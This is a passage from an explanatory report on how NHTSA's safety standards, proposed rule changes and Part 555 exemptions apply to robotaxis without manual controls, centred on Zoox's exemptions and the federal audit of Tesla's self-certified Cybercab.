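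A May 2022 letter from NHTSA's chief counsel supports the narrower reading. She was replying to a lawyer for a manufacturer that was testing several automated vehicles under the exception. The manufacturer planned to seek an exemption before deploying identical vehicles commercially, even though it would keep them all in one fleet and sell none to consumers. The chief counsel associated the exception with testing and the exemption with "sale or other commercial deployment." She was answering a different question, so the letter does not settle whether a test can include paying passengers. But she and the lawyer evidently both assumed that a commercial fleet would need more than the testing exception.

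Tesla's employee rides on its own campus probably raised fewer difficulties because they stayed off public roads. On Austin's streets, Tesla could defend unpaid employee rides as evaluation more easily than customer rides, especially if it used the employee rides to find faults before the launch.

The lawyer asked whether the test vehicles could later join the commercial fleet. NHTSA thought this would be logical, despite the promise not to sell the test vehicles, if they were identical to vehicles it had exempted. But its regulations allow exemptions only for vehicles built on or after the date the exemption takes effect, and the chief counsel recommended changing that text first. A manufacturer that expects to need an exemption therefore has a reason to limit how many test cars it builds, since it may not be able to use them commercially afterwards.

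## The federal proposals to drop manual-control requirements

On 25 June 2026, five days before Tesla announced its Austin tests, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that no human will ever drive. The change would remove the clearest conflict between the Cybercab and the federal standards, but there was no sign of a final rule by early December.

### A proposal that many took for a decision

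On the day of the announcement, Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported that NHTSA "is dropping" the mandate. A week later, J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) described the mandate as already removed, in line with earlier actions on wipers and mirrors. NHTSA had by then proposed a change for wipers but none for mirrors. In October, Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* still referred to NHTSA's "earlier decision to drop" the pedal requirement.

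NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* opens by saying that the agency is beginning a rulemaking, but it lists the changes in the present tense, starting with "Removes requirements". Anyone who skipped to the list could think the rule had already changed.

To amend a standard, NHTSA normally publishes the proposed text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and collects public comments. It then publishes a final rule with an effective date. The brake proposal appeared on 26 June, with comments due by 27 July. The law firm Varnum asked for more time, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 26 August, eight days before Tesla began paid rides. Sidley reminded manufacturers that the existing brake standard applies until a final rule takes effect.

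Even a final rule might not help Tesla immediately. NHTSA's proposal on wipers and defrosters would apply to vehicles built from 180 days after the agency publishes the final rule. If NHTSA set the same delay for the brake rule and published it on 4 January 2027, the rule would cover only Cybercabs built from early July.

### What would replace the pedal

The exception would cover only cars that have an automated driving system and no "manually operated driving controls," a term NHTSA defined in 2022. An automated car with such controls would still need a foot pedal for the service brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. A Model Y in Tesla's Robotaxi service would therefore need its brake pedal even with nobody in the front seats.

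In a car without manual controls, onboard systems would have to apply both brakes. NHTSA would not permit a design that relied solely on braking commands from outside the vehicle, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Such a car would be unable to brake whenever it lost its connection. Tesla could presumably still let remote staff stop a Cybercab, as long as the car could also brake by itself.

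The proposal would define the "service brake control" in such a car as the part that turns an electronic command into braking force, such as a motor that pushes a rod in the brake system. Stopping distance would be measured from the moment the driving system sends the command, so any delay in the motor's response would add to the distance. At 100 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second would use up 2.8 of the 70 metres that the standard allows.

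NHTSA would keep the existing stopping distances, including 70 metres for cool brakes, and the limit on how long the wheels may lock. After repeated braking has heated the brakes, the car makes two more stops from 100 km/h and must complete at least one within 89 metres, as Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety and compliance specialist, explained in Automotive Testing Technology International. The hot stop requires an average deceleration of about 4.3 m/s², roughly four-fifths of that required for the cold stop.

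The limits on pedal force are harder to replace. NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify the command that testers should send instead. Shete pointed out that the industry has not agreed on which electronic signal corresponds to a driver braking in a panic. One company might specify a target deceleration and another a position for the motor. To send either command, an independent laboratory would need details of the car's internal network that manufacturers normally keep secret. It would therefore probably need Tesla's cooperation to test a Cybercab's brakes, whereas it can test a Model Y's by pressing the pedal.

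Hot brakes complicate testing further because they grip less for the same pressure. The existing test limits how hard the tester may press the pedal, so weak hot brakes show up as a longer stop. A computer that aims for a set deceleration will raise the pressure to compensate, which hides the weakness until the system reaches its maximum pressure. According to Shete, NHTSA has not resolved whether testers should switch this compensation off. Leaving it on seems the fairer basis for a pass or a fail, because it would measure the car as passengers will use it. A test with the compensation off would still be worth running, because it would show how much margin the brakes have left.

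For cars with no driver, NHTSA also proposed that passengers in every seat must be able to see the brake warning light, so that they can decide whether to use the car. The Cybercab's center screen could probably serve both of its seats. NHTSA asked the public whether an app notification might work better. A notification would at least reach people before they got in, when they could still choose another ride. Under the proposal, the light would no longer have to come on when the parking brake is set, since the software monitors that brake.

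NHTSA would no longer require the parking brake on any light vehicle, with or without a pedal, to work by friction. A manufacturer could use a mechanical lock on the drivetrain instead. The brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing uphill or downhill, and stay engaged by mechanical means alone, so that a power failure could not release it.

One reason for removing the brake pedal is that a passenger might press it by accident and interfere with the driving software. But the pedal also lets a passenger stop the car directly, and NHTSA did not propose a substitute. In a footnote that Sidley quotes, the agency takes "no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to stop an automated car, or how the car should respond. For now, it plans to use its authority over safety defects, and it plans to address the issue later in standards for automated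 driving. Tesla could therefore remove the Stop button from the Cybercab's ceiling and still meet the amended brake standard, although NHTSA might then treat the missing button as a defect.

### Eight rulemakings on ten standards

The brake proposal is part of the Automated Vehicle Framework, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced in April 2025. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the framework's three principles are to prioritize the safety of automated vehicles already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. Besides rewriting standards, NHTSA has used the framework to open research exemptions to vehicles built in the United States, reduce crash-reporting duties, and start work on requirements for how well automated cars drive.

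According to Sidley, the Department of Transportation published an agenda in July 2026 listing eight rulemakings that would adapt ten standards to cars without human drivers. An agenda entry only announces a plan. By early December, NHTSA had published proposals in five of the eight but had apparently finalized none.

| Standard | Change for cars without manual controls | Status in early December 2026 |
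|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | No display of the selected gear | Proposed 16 March |
| 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | No defroster, wipers or washer | Proposed 16 March; comments closed 15 April |
| 110, tyre placard | Label on the left side or another place NHTSA approves | Proposed 1 April; comments closed 1 May |
| 135, brakes | No foot pedal or manual parking brake control | Proposed 26 June; comments closed 26 August |
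| 108, lighting | Fewer requirements for turn-signal, hazard and headlamp controls; optional cyan lamps | Proposed 26 October; comments closed 25 November |
| 111, rear visibility | System must detect the test cylinders behind the car | On the agenda; apparently no proposal yet |
| 126, stability control | Requirements that do not depend on a steering wheel | On the agenda; apparently no proposal yet |
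| 201 and 208, occupant protection | New look at the sun visor requirement | On the agenda; apparently no proposal yet |

NHTSA called the brake proposal its fifth update, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) counted four proposals by the end of June. NHTSA was evidently counting standards, and the notice on defrosters and wipers covers two.

Some of the proposed changes are small. Standard No. 110 requires a label with tyre information on the "driver's side", but a car without a driver's seat has no such side, so a carmaker that wanted to certify a Cybercab would have had to guess which side NHTSA meant. National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) reported that the agency gave the public 30 days to comment on moving the label.

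The lighting proposal would let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan lamps to show other road users when software is driving and nobody on board is expected to watch the road, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). The lamps would shine steadily and sit at least 15 inches above the ground. NHTSA did not propose requiring them because it lacked enough information about their benefits.

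Potter noted that Mercedes-Benz tested similar turquoise lights in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. The lights on a Mercedes would show pedestrians whether the person behind the wheel has to watch the road. A Cybercab would keep them lit throughout every trip, and they would mostly help people who did not recognize the car. The proposed changes to the rules on switches matter more to Tesla, because they would limit certain requirements for turn-signal, hazard and headlamp controls to cars with manual driving controls.

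For the Cybercab, the largest gap in the table is the missing proposal on mirrors. Even if NHTSA adopted all five published proposals unchanged, Standard No. 111 would still require mirrors that the car does not have. NHTSA suggested in its brake announcement that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once its updates are complete, but the updates it listed covered only gear displays, defrosters and wipers, tyre labels and brakes. That could happen for the Cybercab only after NHTSA had also dealt with mirrors. Standard No. 101, on controls and displays, is not among the ten standards, although Sidley considers it a candidate for a later update.

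NHTSA seems to have kept the proposals short to finish them sooner. The early 2026 proposals are much more concise than its 2022 rule on crash protection, which contained more than 15,000 words of new regulatory text, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposals are also simpler than the changes Virginia Tech researchers had drafted for the standards on gear displays, defrosters and wipers.

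In April 2026 NHTSA delayed new requirements for seat belt warnings until September 2028, but refused a request to adapt the visual warnings to automated cars without a driver's seat. Covington reported that the agency considered the request outside the scope of that rule and wanted to study how warnings should work in such cars. Two months later the agency proposed a solution for the brake warning light, so the Cybercab could have a settled rule for that light while the rule for its seat belt warnings remains unsettled.

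### The final rules of July 2026

NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June, and at least two took effect on 6 July, less than a week after Tesla announced its tests. The rules removed obsolete text from some of its standards but did not make it legal to sell a car without a brake pedal.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026), a typical example, deleted a roof-strength standard that dated from 1973. Since the 2016 model year, all vehicles it covered have had to meet an upgraded version that remains in force, so the deletion did not weaken any car's roof.

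NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 204; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2026) changes the standard on how far a crash pushes the steering wheel back towards the driver. The standard no longer applies to vehicles that a manufacturer has certified to the frontal crash requirements of Standard No. 208. This spares the makers of ordinary cars a duplicate requirement. Although the rule concerns steering wheels, it does not affect whether a car such as the Cybercab needs a brake pedal or mirrors.

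A January 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation. NHTSA designated each of the 14 rules as one such action, and the agenda also labels the proposals for automated cars deregulatory. Those proposals could therefore help to offset new rules, perhaps including any that NHTSA eventually writes on how automated cars must drive.

### Is it too early to remove the equipment rules?

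The proposals are easy to justify for most of the equipment, such as wipers on a car that nobody drives. NHTSA expects no loss of safety from dropping the wiper requirement, and a manufacturer could still fit wipers if its cameras needed them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, described the policy as "tearing down pointless barriers to innovative designs". In January NHTSA had asked the public which standards no longer serve a purpose. It received nearly forty comments, and the provisions they identified included manual-control requirements that may hold back automated cars.

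Even critics who accept all of this can object to NHTSA removing equipment requirements before it has any test of whether the software can drive. Safety groups raised a related concern about AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles that NHTSA proposed in January 2025. Crowell & Moring reported that the National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted participation to be mandatory, arguing that "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads in unpredictable conditions.

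NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on 26 June, the day it published the brake proposal. Participating companies would have had to report and disclose information about their operations in return for possible exemptions from the standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. NHTSA concluded that too few companies would take part for the programme to be of much value. That is a fair reason to drop a voluntary programme, but it could equally have been a reason to make the reporting compulsory, as the safety council wanted.

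The pedal requirement never tested how well software drives, which weakens the objection about order. But the requirement has had a useful side effect, because a company that wants to sell or commercially deploy a car without a pedal needs an exemption, and NHTSA can then examine the car beforehand and set conditions on where and how it operates. If the brake proposal and the other necessary changes became final, the company could certify the car itself, with no prior review.

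However, this side effect is a poor way to choose which cars to examine. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis run closely related software but need no exemption because they have pedals. A pedestrian faces much the same risk from either car if the software fails to detect them. Keeping the pedal requirement would preserve a review of the Cybercab but leave the Model Y unexamined. A requirement for how both cars drive would be better, so the main question is how long NHTSA will take to write one.

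### NHTSA's answer to the critics

The agency acknowledges that its brake proposal does not address whether a car brakes at the right moment. It calls this "an independent question" about the driving system's performance and is working on separate requirements. According to the July agenda, it expects to identify "behavioral competencies", the driving skills an automated car must have, and to test each one in an objective, practicable and repeatable way. It also plans to cover the areas where the system drives and to find measures that predict and track safety.

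A test might have a dummy step out from behind a parked van at a fixed distance from a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. That would be objective and repeatable, but a company could tune its software to pass that exact scene, and real pedestrians step out in many other ways. If NHTSA varied the scene without warning, it would be harder for companies to tune their software to the test, but also harder to give every manufacturer the same test. The agency has to solve this kind of problem for every skill it wants to test.

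NHTSA's project on assessing automated driving is still at what the agenda calls the pre-rule stage, in which the agency would ask the public how to do the assessment. It would then need to write a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. Sidley doubts that the current administration will finish. The equipment changes are much further along, so for several years federal rules could permit cars without pedals without requiring a test of their driving.

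On 24 June, the day before the brake announcement, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved a global regulation on automated driving, with American support. It sets performance requirements and ways to assess them, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking. NHTSA describes its project as the first set of standards that could satisfy the strict objectivity requirements of American law, which suggests it does not expect to simply copy the UN text.

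In the meantime NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls, which does not require a driving standard. On 6 May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, another robotaxi company operating in Texas, after crashes that involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles and avoiding stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA's investigators had watched video of several incidents and read the reports Avride had to file.

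Recall powers are a serious answer because a software fix can reach a whole fleet quickly. But NHTSA usually learns of a fault from a crash, and the first fix may not work, as Waymo found when its cars drove into standing water after a recall. The agency also depends on companies to report crashes. It reduced those reporting duties in June 2025, although it says companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. It now plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation.

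NHTSA is also drafting its first major guidance for developers of automated cars since 2017. At a public forum in March 2026, its staff said they would seek comments on remote assistance and on how emergency crews deal with the cars. Both topics matter for the Cybercab, but Tesla would not be legally required to follow the guidance.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could lift the manual-control requirements faster than NHTSA can by amending its standards one at a time. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow developers to leave out manual driving controls and would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles. Depending on its final wording, the Act might also settle whether a car without a brake pedal satisfies Congress's rule that the brake must be pressed before the car shifts out of park.

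The bill would let manufacturers remove manual controls but also require NHTSA to regulate how the cars drive, which partly meets the critics' objection. How fully it does so would depend on the deadlines. If manufacturers could remove the controls immediately and NHTSA had several years to write the driving rules, the same gap would remain in the meantime.

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 is more modest. It would require NHTSA to review its standards every four years and decide on exemption requests within one year. A third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, had progressed further by late June, with approval from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. It would set federal safety requirements for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles but would not order NHTSA to write similar ones for cars. Covington listed all three bills as pending at that point and considered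 the path to a comprehensive federal law uncertain.

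## Exemptions: the route taken by Zoox and others

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to exempt a vehicle from particular requirements for a limited time, instead of waiting for NHTSA or Congress to change the standards. This is called a Part 555 exemption, after the part of the federal regulations that contains the procedure. Tesla has not asked for one, but in July 2026 Zoox received one for a robotaxi with no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. Zoox is the closest precedent for the Cybercab because Zoox, like Tesla, first certified its car without an exemption.

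### How a company gets a Part 555 exemption

The applicant must rely on at least one of four legal grounds. A company that has tried in good faith to comply can claim substantial economic hardship, but not if it makes more than 10,000 vehicles a year, as Tesla does. Two other grounds cover the development or field testing of a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle. Zoox used the fourth, that complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

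An electric car such as the Cybercab could presumably seek an exemption on the low-emission ground. The safety test there is easier to pass, because it requires only that the exemption not "unreasonably lower" the vehicle's safety.

A company applying on the same legal basis as Zoox explains, for each requirement it cannot meet, how the vehicle is as safe without meeting it, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. For a missing brake pedal, it might show that the vehicle's stopping distance, measured from the computer's braking command, is no greater than that of a car with a pedal. The legal test is the overall level of safety, so a company could in principle make up for a small loss in one area with a gain in another.

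NHTSA announces the application in the Federal Register and publishes the documents, with confidential parts blacked out. It often asks the company for more information before it invites public comments. To grant the exemption, the agency must find that one of the four grounds applies and that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act. It publishes its reasons either way, and a rejected applicant can apply again with new evidence.

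NHTSA can attach whatever conditions it considers appropriate to an exemption, and they apply for the life of each vehicle. Except in hardship cases, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years. NHTSA cannot raise the 2,500 cap because Congress wrote it into the Safety Act. The two-year limit applies only to production, so a robotaxi built in the final month could stay in service for years.

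A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption expires generally keeps the exemption until NHTSA decides. The agency can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest, or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person can petition NHTSA to end an exemption early.

### What NHTSA changed

Only one company had received a Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle by June 2025, according to Sidley's *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Transportation Secretary Duffy acknowledged that critics had "rightly" complained about a process that took years. In a letter of 13 June, NHTSA (2025) promised to decide most applications "within months rather than years".

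NHTSA blamed two problems for the delays. It repeatedly had to ask applicants for more information, so it promised clearer instructions. It had also been trying to write one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which is difficult when the software may start on a few slow streets and later drive across a city. The agency decided to put the detailed conditions in separate letters, now called operational authorizations, which it can revise as the vehicle improves or problems appear. It can then focus its first review on what the vehicle can do at the time.

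In July 2026 NHTSA also used an interim final rule to let the agency's head extend an exemption to vehicles built before it took effect. Its chief counsel had pointed out in 2022 that exemptions could not cover such vehicles. A company can therefore start production before it has an exemption, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*. If Tesla ever needed an exemption, the Cybercabs it had already built would no longer be automatically excluded, although the limit of 2,500 a year would still apply.

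### Zoox certifies its own robotaxi

Zoox's electric robotaxi has two rows of seats that face each other and a top speed of 75 miles an hour. When Zoox certified the car in mid-2022, the company had few other ways to put it on public roads. Zoox was founded in 2014, which made it too new to qualify for the exception for test vehicles. NHTSA offered research and demonstration exemptions only for imported vehicles, and Zoox built its cars in the United States. The remaining option was a Part 555 exemption, which could take years to get.

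In early 2023 Zoox began testing the car on public roads in California. NHTSA opened an audit query into how Zoox had certified the car after seeing published material that suggested it might not comply. InsideEVs dates the investigation to 2022, while *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* (2025) gives March 2023. The later date is more likely, because NHTSA numbered the case AQ23001. During the investigation, an NHTSA inspection report listed multiple violations of the standards, according to InsideEVs.

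Zoox described its dispute with NHTSA in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025). The company said it had certified the car in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. NHTSA held that even a car no human can drive needs certain hand and foot controls, as well as windshield wipers and mirrors. Zoox replied that the agency had already accepted that such cars do not need a driver's seat or some of the manual controls, which arguably made the other requirements ambiguous. Zoox thought NHTSA could settle the matter by issuing an interpretation, but the agency insisted on an exemption.

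Zoox was probably referring to NHTSA's 2022 rule on crash protection. If so, its argument was weak on the brake pedal, because that rule did not change the brake standard. But NHTSA did not stop Zoox, which kept driving its cars throughout the investigation, expanded to Las Vegas and San Francisco, and gave rides to employees and their friends and families.

### An exemption for free rides

In April 2025, NHTSA opened its research and demonstration exemptions to American-built vehicles. Until then, the exemptions had mostly supported small trials. NHTSA reported that from 2016 through 2025 it issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles in over 360 projects.

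Zoox applied for an exemption on 5 June 2025. It said it would keep operating its cars in the meantime and expected the exemption to resolve NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA (2025) granted the request on 4 August and closed the investigation. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement on the cars that they met all federal standards, but it did not have to admit that it had been wrong to certify them.

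The exemption covered only the vehicles on an attached list, and Zoox could not keep any fares. It could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had reported on a month of driving and met with NHTSA. The agency barred driving in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 miles an hour. A trained remote assistant had to be ready at all times to make each car stop or pull over, and staff had to be available to go to a stranded car and move it.

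Zoox had to report a crash within one business day. It had five business days to report a car that was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. These conditions gave NHTSA more detail about how the cars drove than it would normally receive from a company that certifies its own vehicles, though they had little to do with the missing pedal.

### The commercial exemption of July 2026

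Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received permission for free rides. NHTSA asked further questions, which Zoox answered in January. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), the agency opened the application for comment on 11 March 2026. It received 120 comments. The exemption took effect on 31 July, four days before the earlier one expired.

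The process took 343 days, just within NHTSA's promise of months rather than years. More than half of that time passed before the public could comment on the merits, so better applications might save more time than a shorter comment period.

NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards:

- No. 103, windshield defrosting;
- No. 104, wipers and washers;
- No. 108, lighting;
- No. 111, rear visibility;
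- No. 135, brakes;
- No. 201, protection from impacts with the interior;
- No. 205, window glass;
- No. 208, crash protection.

The car still has to meet the rest of each standard. NHTSA's planned changes to Nos. 201 and 208 concern sun visors and warning labels, so Zoox probably needed exemptions from requirements like these, not from the crash tests.

Zoox did not ask for an exemption from Standard No. 126, on stability control. This fits NHTSA's 2020 view that a car can be certified without a steering wheel if only the official test requires one. Standard No. 205, on windows, is not on the agency's list of standards to change, so Zoox might still need an exemption for its windows after NHTSA changes the rules on pedals and mirrors.

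The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 cars in each of two years and charge for rides, but not to sell the cars to the public. Zoox's remote operators must all be in the United States, and the company must publish maps of where the cars operate, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* adds that Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report every month on events such as unplanned lane departures and traffic citations. Zoox must also be able to stop the entire fleet if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk.

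NHTSA said in its decision that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from an automated driving system when deciding on an exemption, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The agency could ask whether Zoox's car stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal, but could not refuse the exemption on the grounds that the software might brake too late. It granted the exemption even though Zoox had recalled all 105 of its cars earlier in July because they might not detect heavy smoke.

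Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Axios that the ruling would help Tesla certify the Cybercab because it removed any question about the performance of Tesla's driving system. He is right that the standards do not test driving, but driving performance was never the main obstacle to certification. NHTSA exempted Zoox from part of the brake standard because it considers the pedal a requirement, and that reasoning does not help a company that omits the pedal without an exemption.

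Cathy Chase, who heads a highway safety group, told Axios that the government seemed to favour mass deployment before there was evidence that automated vehicles were safe. The conditions partly address her concern, because NHTSA can change or withdraw Zoox's authorization if the cars drive badly. But the agency will learn whether they do mainly from what happens on public roads.

A federal exemption does not replace state permission. Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, but Quartz (2026) reported that it still needed permits from two state agencies in California, where it was already giving free rides.

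### Nuro, General Motors and Waymo

According to Automotive Dive, the only exemption granted before June 2025 went to Nuro in 2020 for the R2, a small, slow electric delivery vehicle that carried no passengers. NHTSA therefore did not have to consider how to protect passengers or how they could stop the vehicle, which makes the R2 a poor guide to how the agency would treat the Cybercab. The R2 is a better precedent for Robomart, whose application for a low-speed driverless vehicle NHTSA was reviewing in July 2026.

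General Motors asked for an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls that it had developed with Honda for Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. Cruise never received it, InsideEVs reported, and General Motors later gave up its robotaxi business. California had also suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, after one of its cars, a conventional model with a steering wheel, dragged a pedestrian. Even without that suspension, the Origin could not have carried paying passengers without federal permission.

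In 2022 General Motors asked NHTSA for an exemption, while Zoox certified that its own car met federal safety standards. Zoox's car was on public roads within a year, while General Motors was still waiting for a decision. Until NHTSA sped up its decisions, a company had good reason to certify its car first and defend the certification later, especially if it could not use the exception for test vehicles.

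Waymo grew out of the Google project that had asked NHTSA about a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal, but it avoided the problem by building its service with cars that have both. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* describes Waymo as dominating the American market. By November 2026, Waymo's Texas fleet was more than twelve times the size of Zoox's entire fleet in July.

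### Time, volume and design

| Route | Time before federal permission | Number of vehicles | Design and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep manual controls (Waymo) | None needed | No exemption limit | Wheel, pedals and mirrors; paid rides |
| Certify without them (Zoox, 2022) | None sought; investigation followed | No exemption limit | No manual controls; risk of a recall |
| Demonstration exemption (Zoox, 2025) | Two months | Listed cars only, 50 at first | No manual controls; free rides |
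| Part 555 exemption (Zoox, 2026) | Eleven months | 2,500 a year for two years | No manual controls; paid rides under conditions |
| Part 555 exemption (Origin, 2022) | Never granted | None | No commercial service |

Waymo avoids the limit by keeping the steering wheel and pedals in its cars, although its software does not need them. They add cost, take up space, and prevent a layout like Zoox's, in which passengers face each other. But Waymo can add cars without asking NHTSA, and a person can get in and drive one away if it blocks a street.

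The annual limit could constrain Zoox if it increases production. It had only 105 cars in July, but its factory in Hayward, California, can expand to 100 a week, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*. At that rate, Zoox would use up a year's allowance in 25 weeks.

Tesla added 1,062 Cybercabs to the Texas list between 1 September and 26 November 2026, or about 12 a day. If it built cars at that rate, it too would reach the limit of 2,500 in less than seven months.

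## Tesla's certification of the Cybercab and the federal audit

Tesla maintains that the 2,500 limit does not apply to the Cybercab. The limit covers only exempted cars, and Tesla says the Cybercab needs no exemption because it already meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. In July, Tesla put the capacity of its Austin plant at more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, WardsAuto reported. At that rate, the plant would use up a year's allowance under an exemption in about a week.

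NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's claim on the day paid rides began. Tesla answered the agency's questions in the autumn but kept the whole reply confidential, so outsiders still don't know why the company thinks a car without a brake pedal complies with federal safety standards.

### Tesla's position

Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercabs it put into service in Austin to all applicable standards, and that it planned to add cars and locations gradually. Both statements are in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page document that opened the audit. The certification is a label on the "driver's" side door pillar, according to Tesla's emergency guide.

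Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, described "a great relationship" with Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, on the July earnings call. He told investors that Tesla had been "open and honest" about its Cybercab plans for years. He stopped short of claiming that the two were "in lockstep", but added, "I feel like we have a partner there", Axios reported.

These remarks are good evidence that NHTSA knew what Tesla was building, but weak evidence that the agency thought the car was legal. Moravy did not claim that the agency thought so. NHTSA also could not have settled the question in private meetings, because a commercial exemption requires a published application and public comments. The agency opened the audit about six weeks after the call.

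Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported in April that Tesla had engineered the Cybercab to comply directly with "updated" federal standards that allow purpose-built autonomous designs. This is partly right. NHTSA updated its crash protection standards in 2022, and a car with no steering wheel can meet them. But NHTSA had not updated the brake or mirror standards by April, and still hadn't when the paid rides began.

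Tesla broke no procedural rule by certifying the Cybercab itself. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, pointed out that every carmaker certifies its own cars. The dispute is about whether a company can truthfully sign the certificate for a car that lacks equipment the standards specify.

### Audit query AQ26002

NHTSA opened the audit query on 3 September 2026 and announced it the next day. The agency is examining "the process and technical data" behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. The audit does not cover how well the car drives.

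NHTSA's opening document gives "public information" as the reason for the audit and mentions no crash or complaint. Anyone could see from a photograph that the car had no steering wheel, so the agency had little need for either.

The document estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, which is more than the number of Cybercabs carrying passengers at the time. NHTSA described the launch fleet as "a small number," and Tesla had only 45 on the Texas list two days earlier. The estimate probably includes cars that Tesla had built but not yet put into service, or expected to build soon. By late November, the Texas list alone had more than 1,000 Cybercabs.

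NHTSA said in its announcement that it investigates when certified vehicles "appear to not adhere" to the standards, so it evidently suspected a problem with the Cybercab. It opened the audit to find out whether Tesla could justify its certification. Opening an audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the law, and NHTSA did not order Tesla to stop the rides in the meantime.

Morrison said that NHTSA supported automated vehicles but, as the regulator, needed "to ensure that all of our laws are followed". The agency was auditing Tesla against several requirements that it hoped to remove in its updates to the standards, which it expected to finish "in the coming months".

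### The special order of 10 September

A week later NHTSA issued a special order, a demand for information that a company must answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) called this an escalation, because an audit query is only a request. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, signed the order and addressed it to Tesla's head of litigation and another senior Tesla lawyer.

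NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) gave the company until 30 September to answer. It required a responsible Tesla officer to swear that the company had searched its documents diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer the order fully or truthfully. Lambert correctly put the possible penalties at up to $139 million, but that is the cap for a related series of daily violations ($139,356,994), and a single continuing failure would take about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach it. Any penalty for wrongly certifying the car would be separate. For the officer who signs the answer, the criminal penalties are more serious, because NHTSA warned that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison.

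The order contains 21 requests. NHTSA first asked for basic information, such as the car's SAE automation level, a photograph of the certification label, the number of cars, and where and in what conditions they operate. It then asked Tesla to list every standard to which it had certified the car and explain how it chose them. For each standard, Tesla had to describe how it established compliance and whether it used physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis.

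#### Temporary controls

In Request 5, NHTSA asked Tesla to confirm whether a person can drive the cars with "temporarily attached" controls. In Request 6, it asked whether Tesla relied on such controls, or on other equipment for a human driver, to certify the cars to any standard. In Request 7, it required Tesla to explain how removing the controls is consistent with the Safety Act's ban on making safety equipment inoperative.

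Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* noted that the order does not establish that Tesla did any of this. But NHTSA evidently takes the possibility seriously, because seven of its later requests about individual standards ask whether Tesla's answer would change if someone had temporarily installed a driver's controls or equipment. This is plausible because Tesla tested many Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA also chose its words carefully when it opened the audit, writing that the cars lack "permanently attached" controls.

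#### Evidence against compliance

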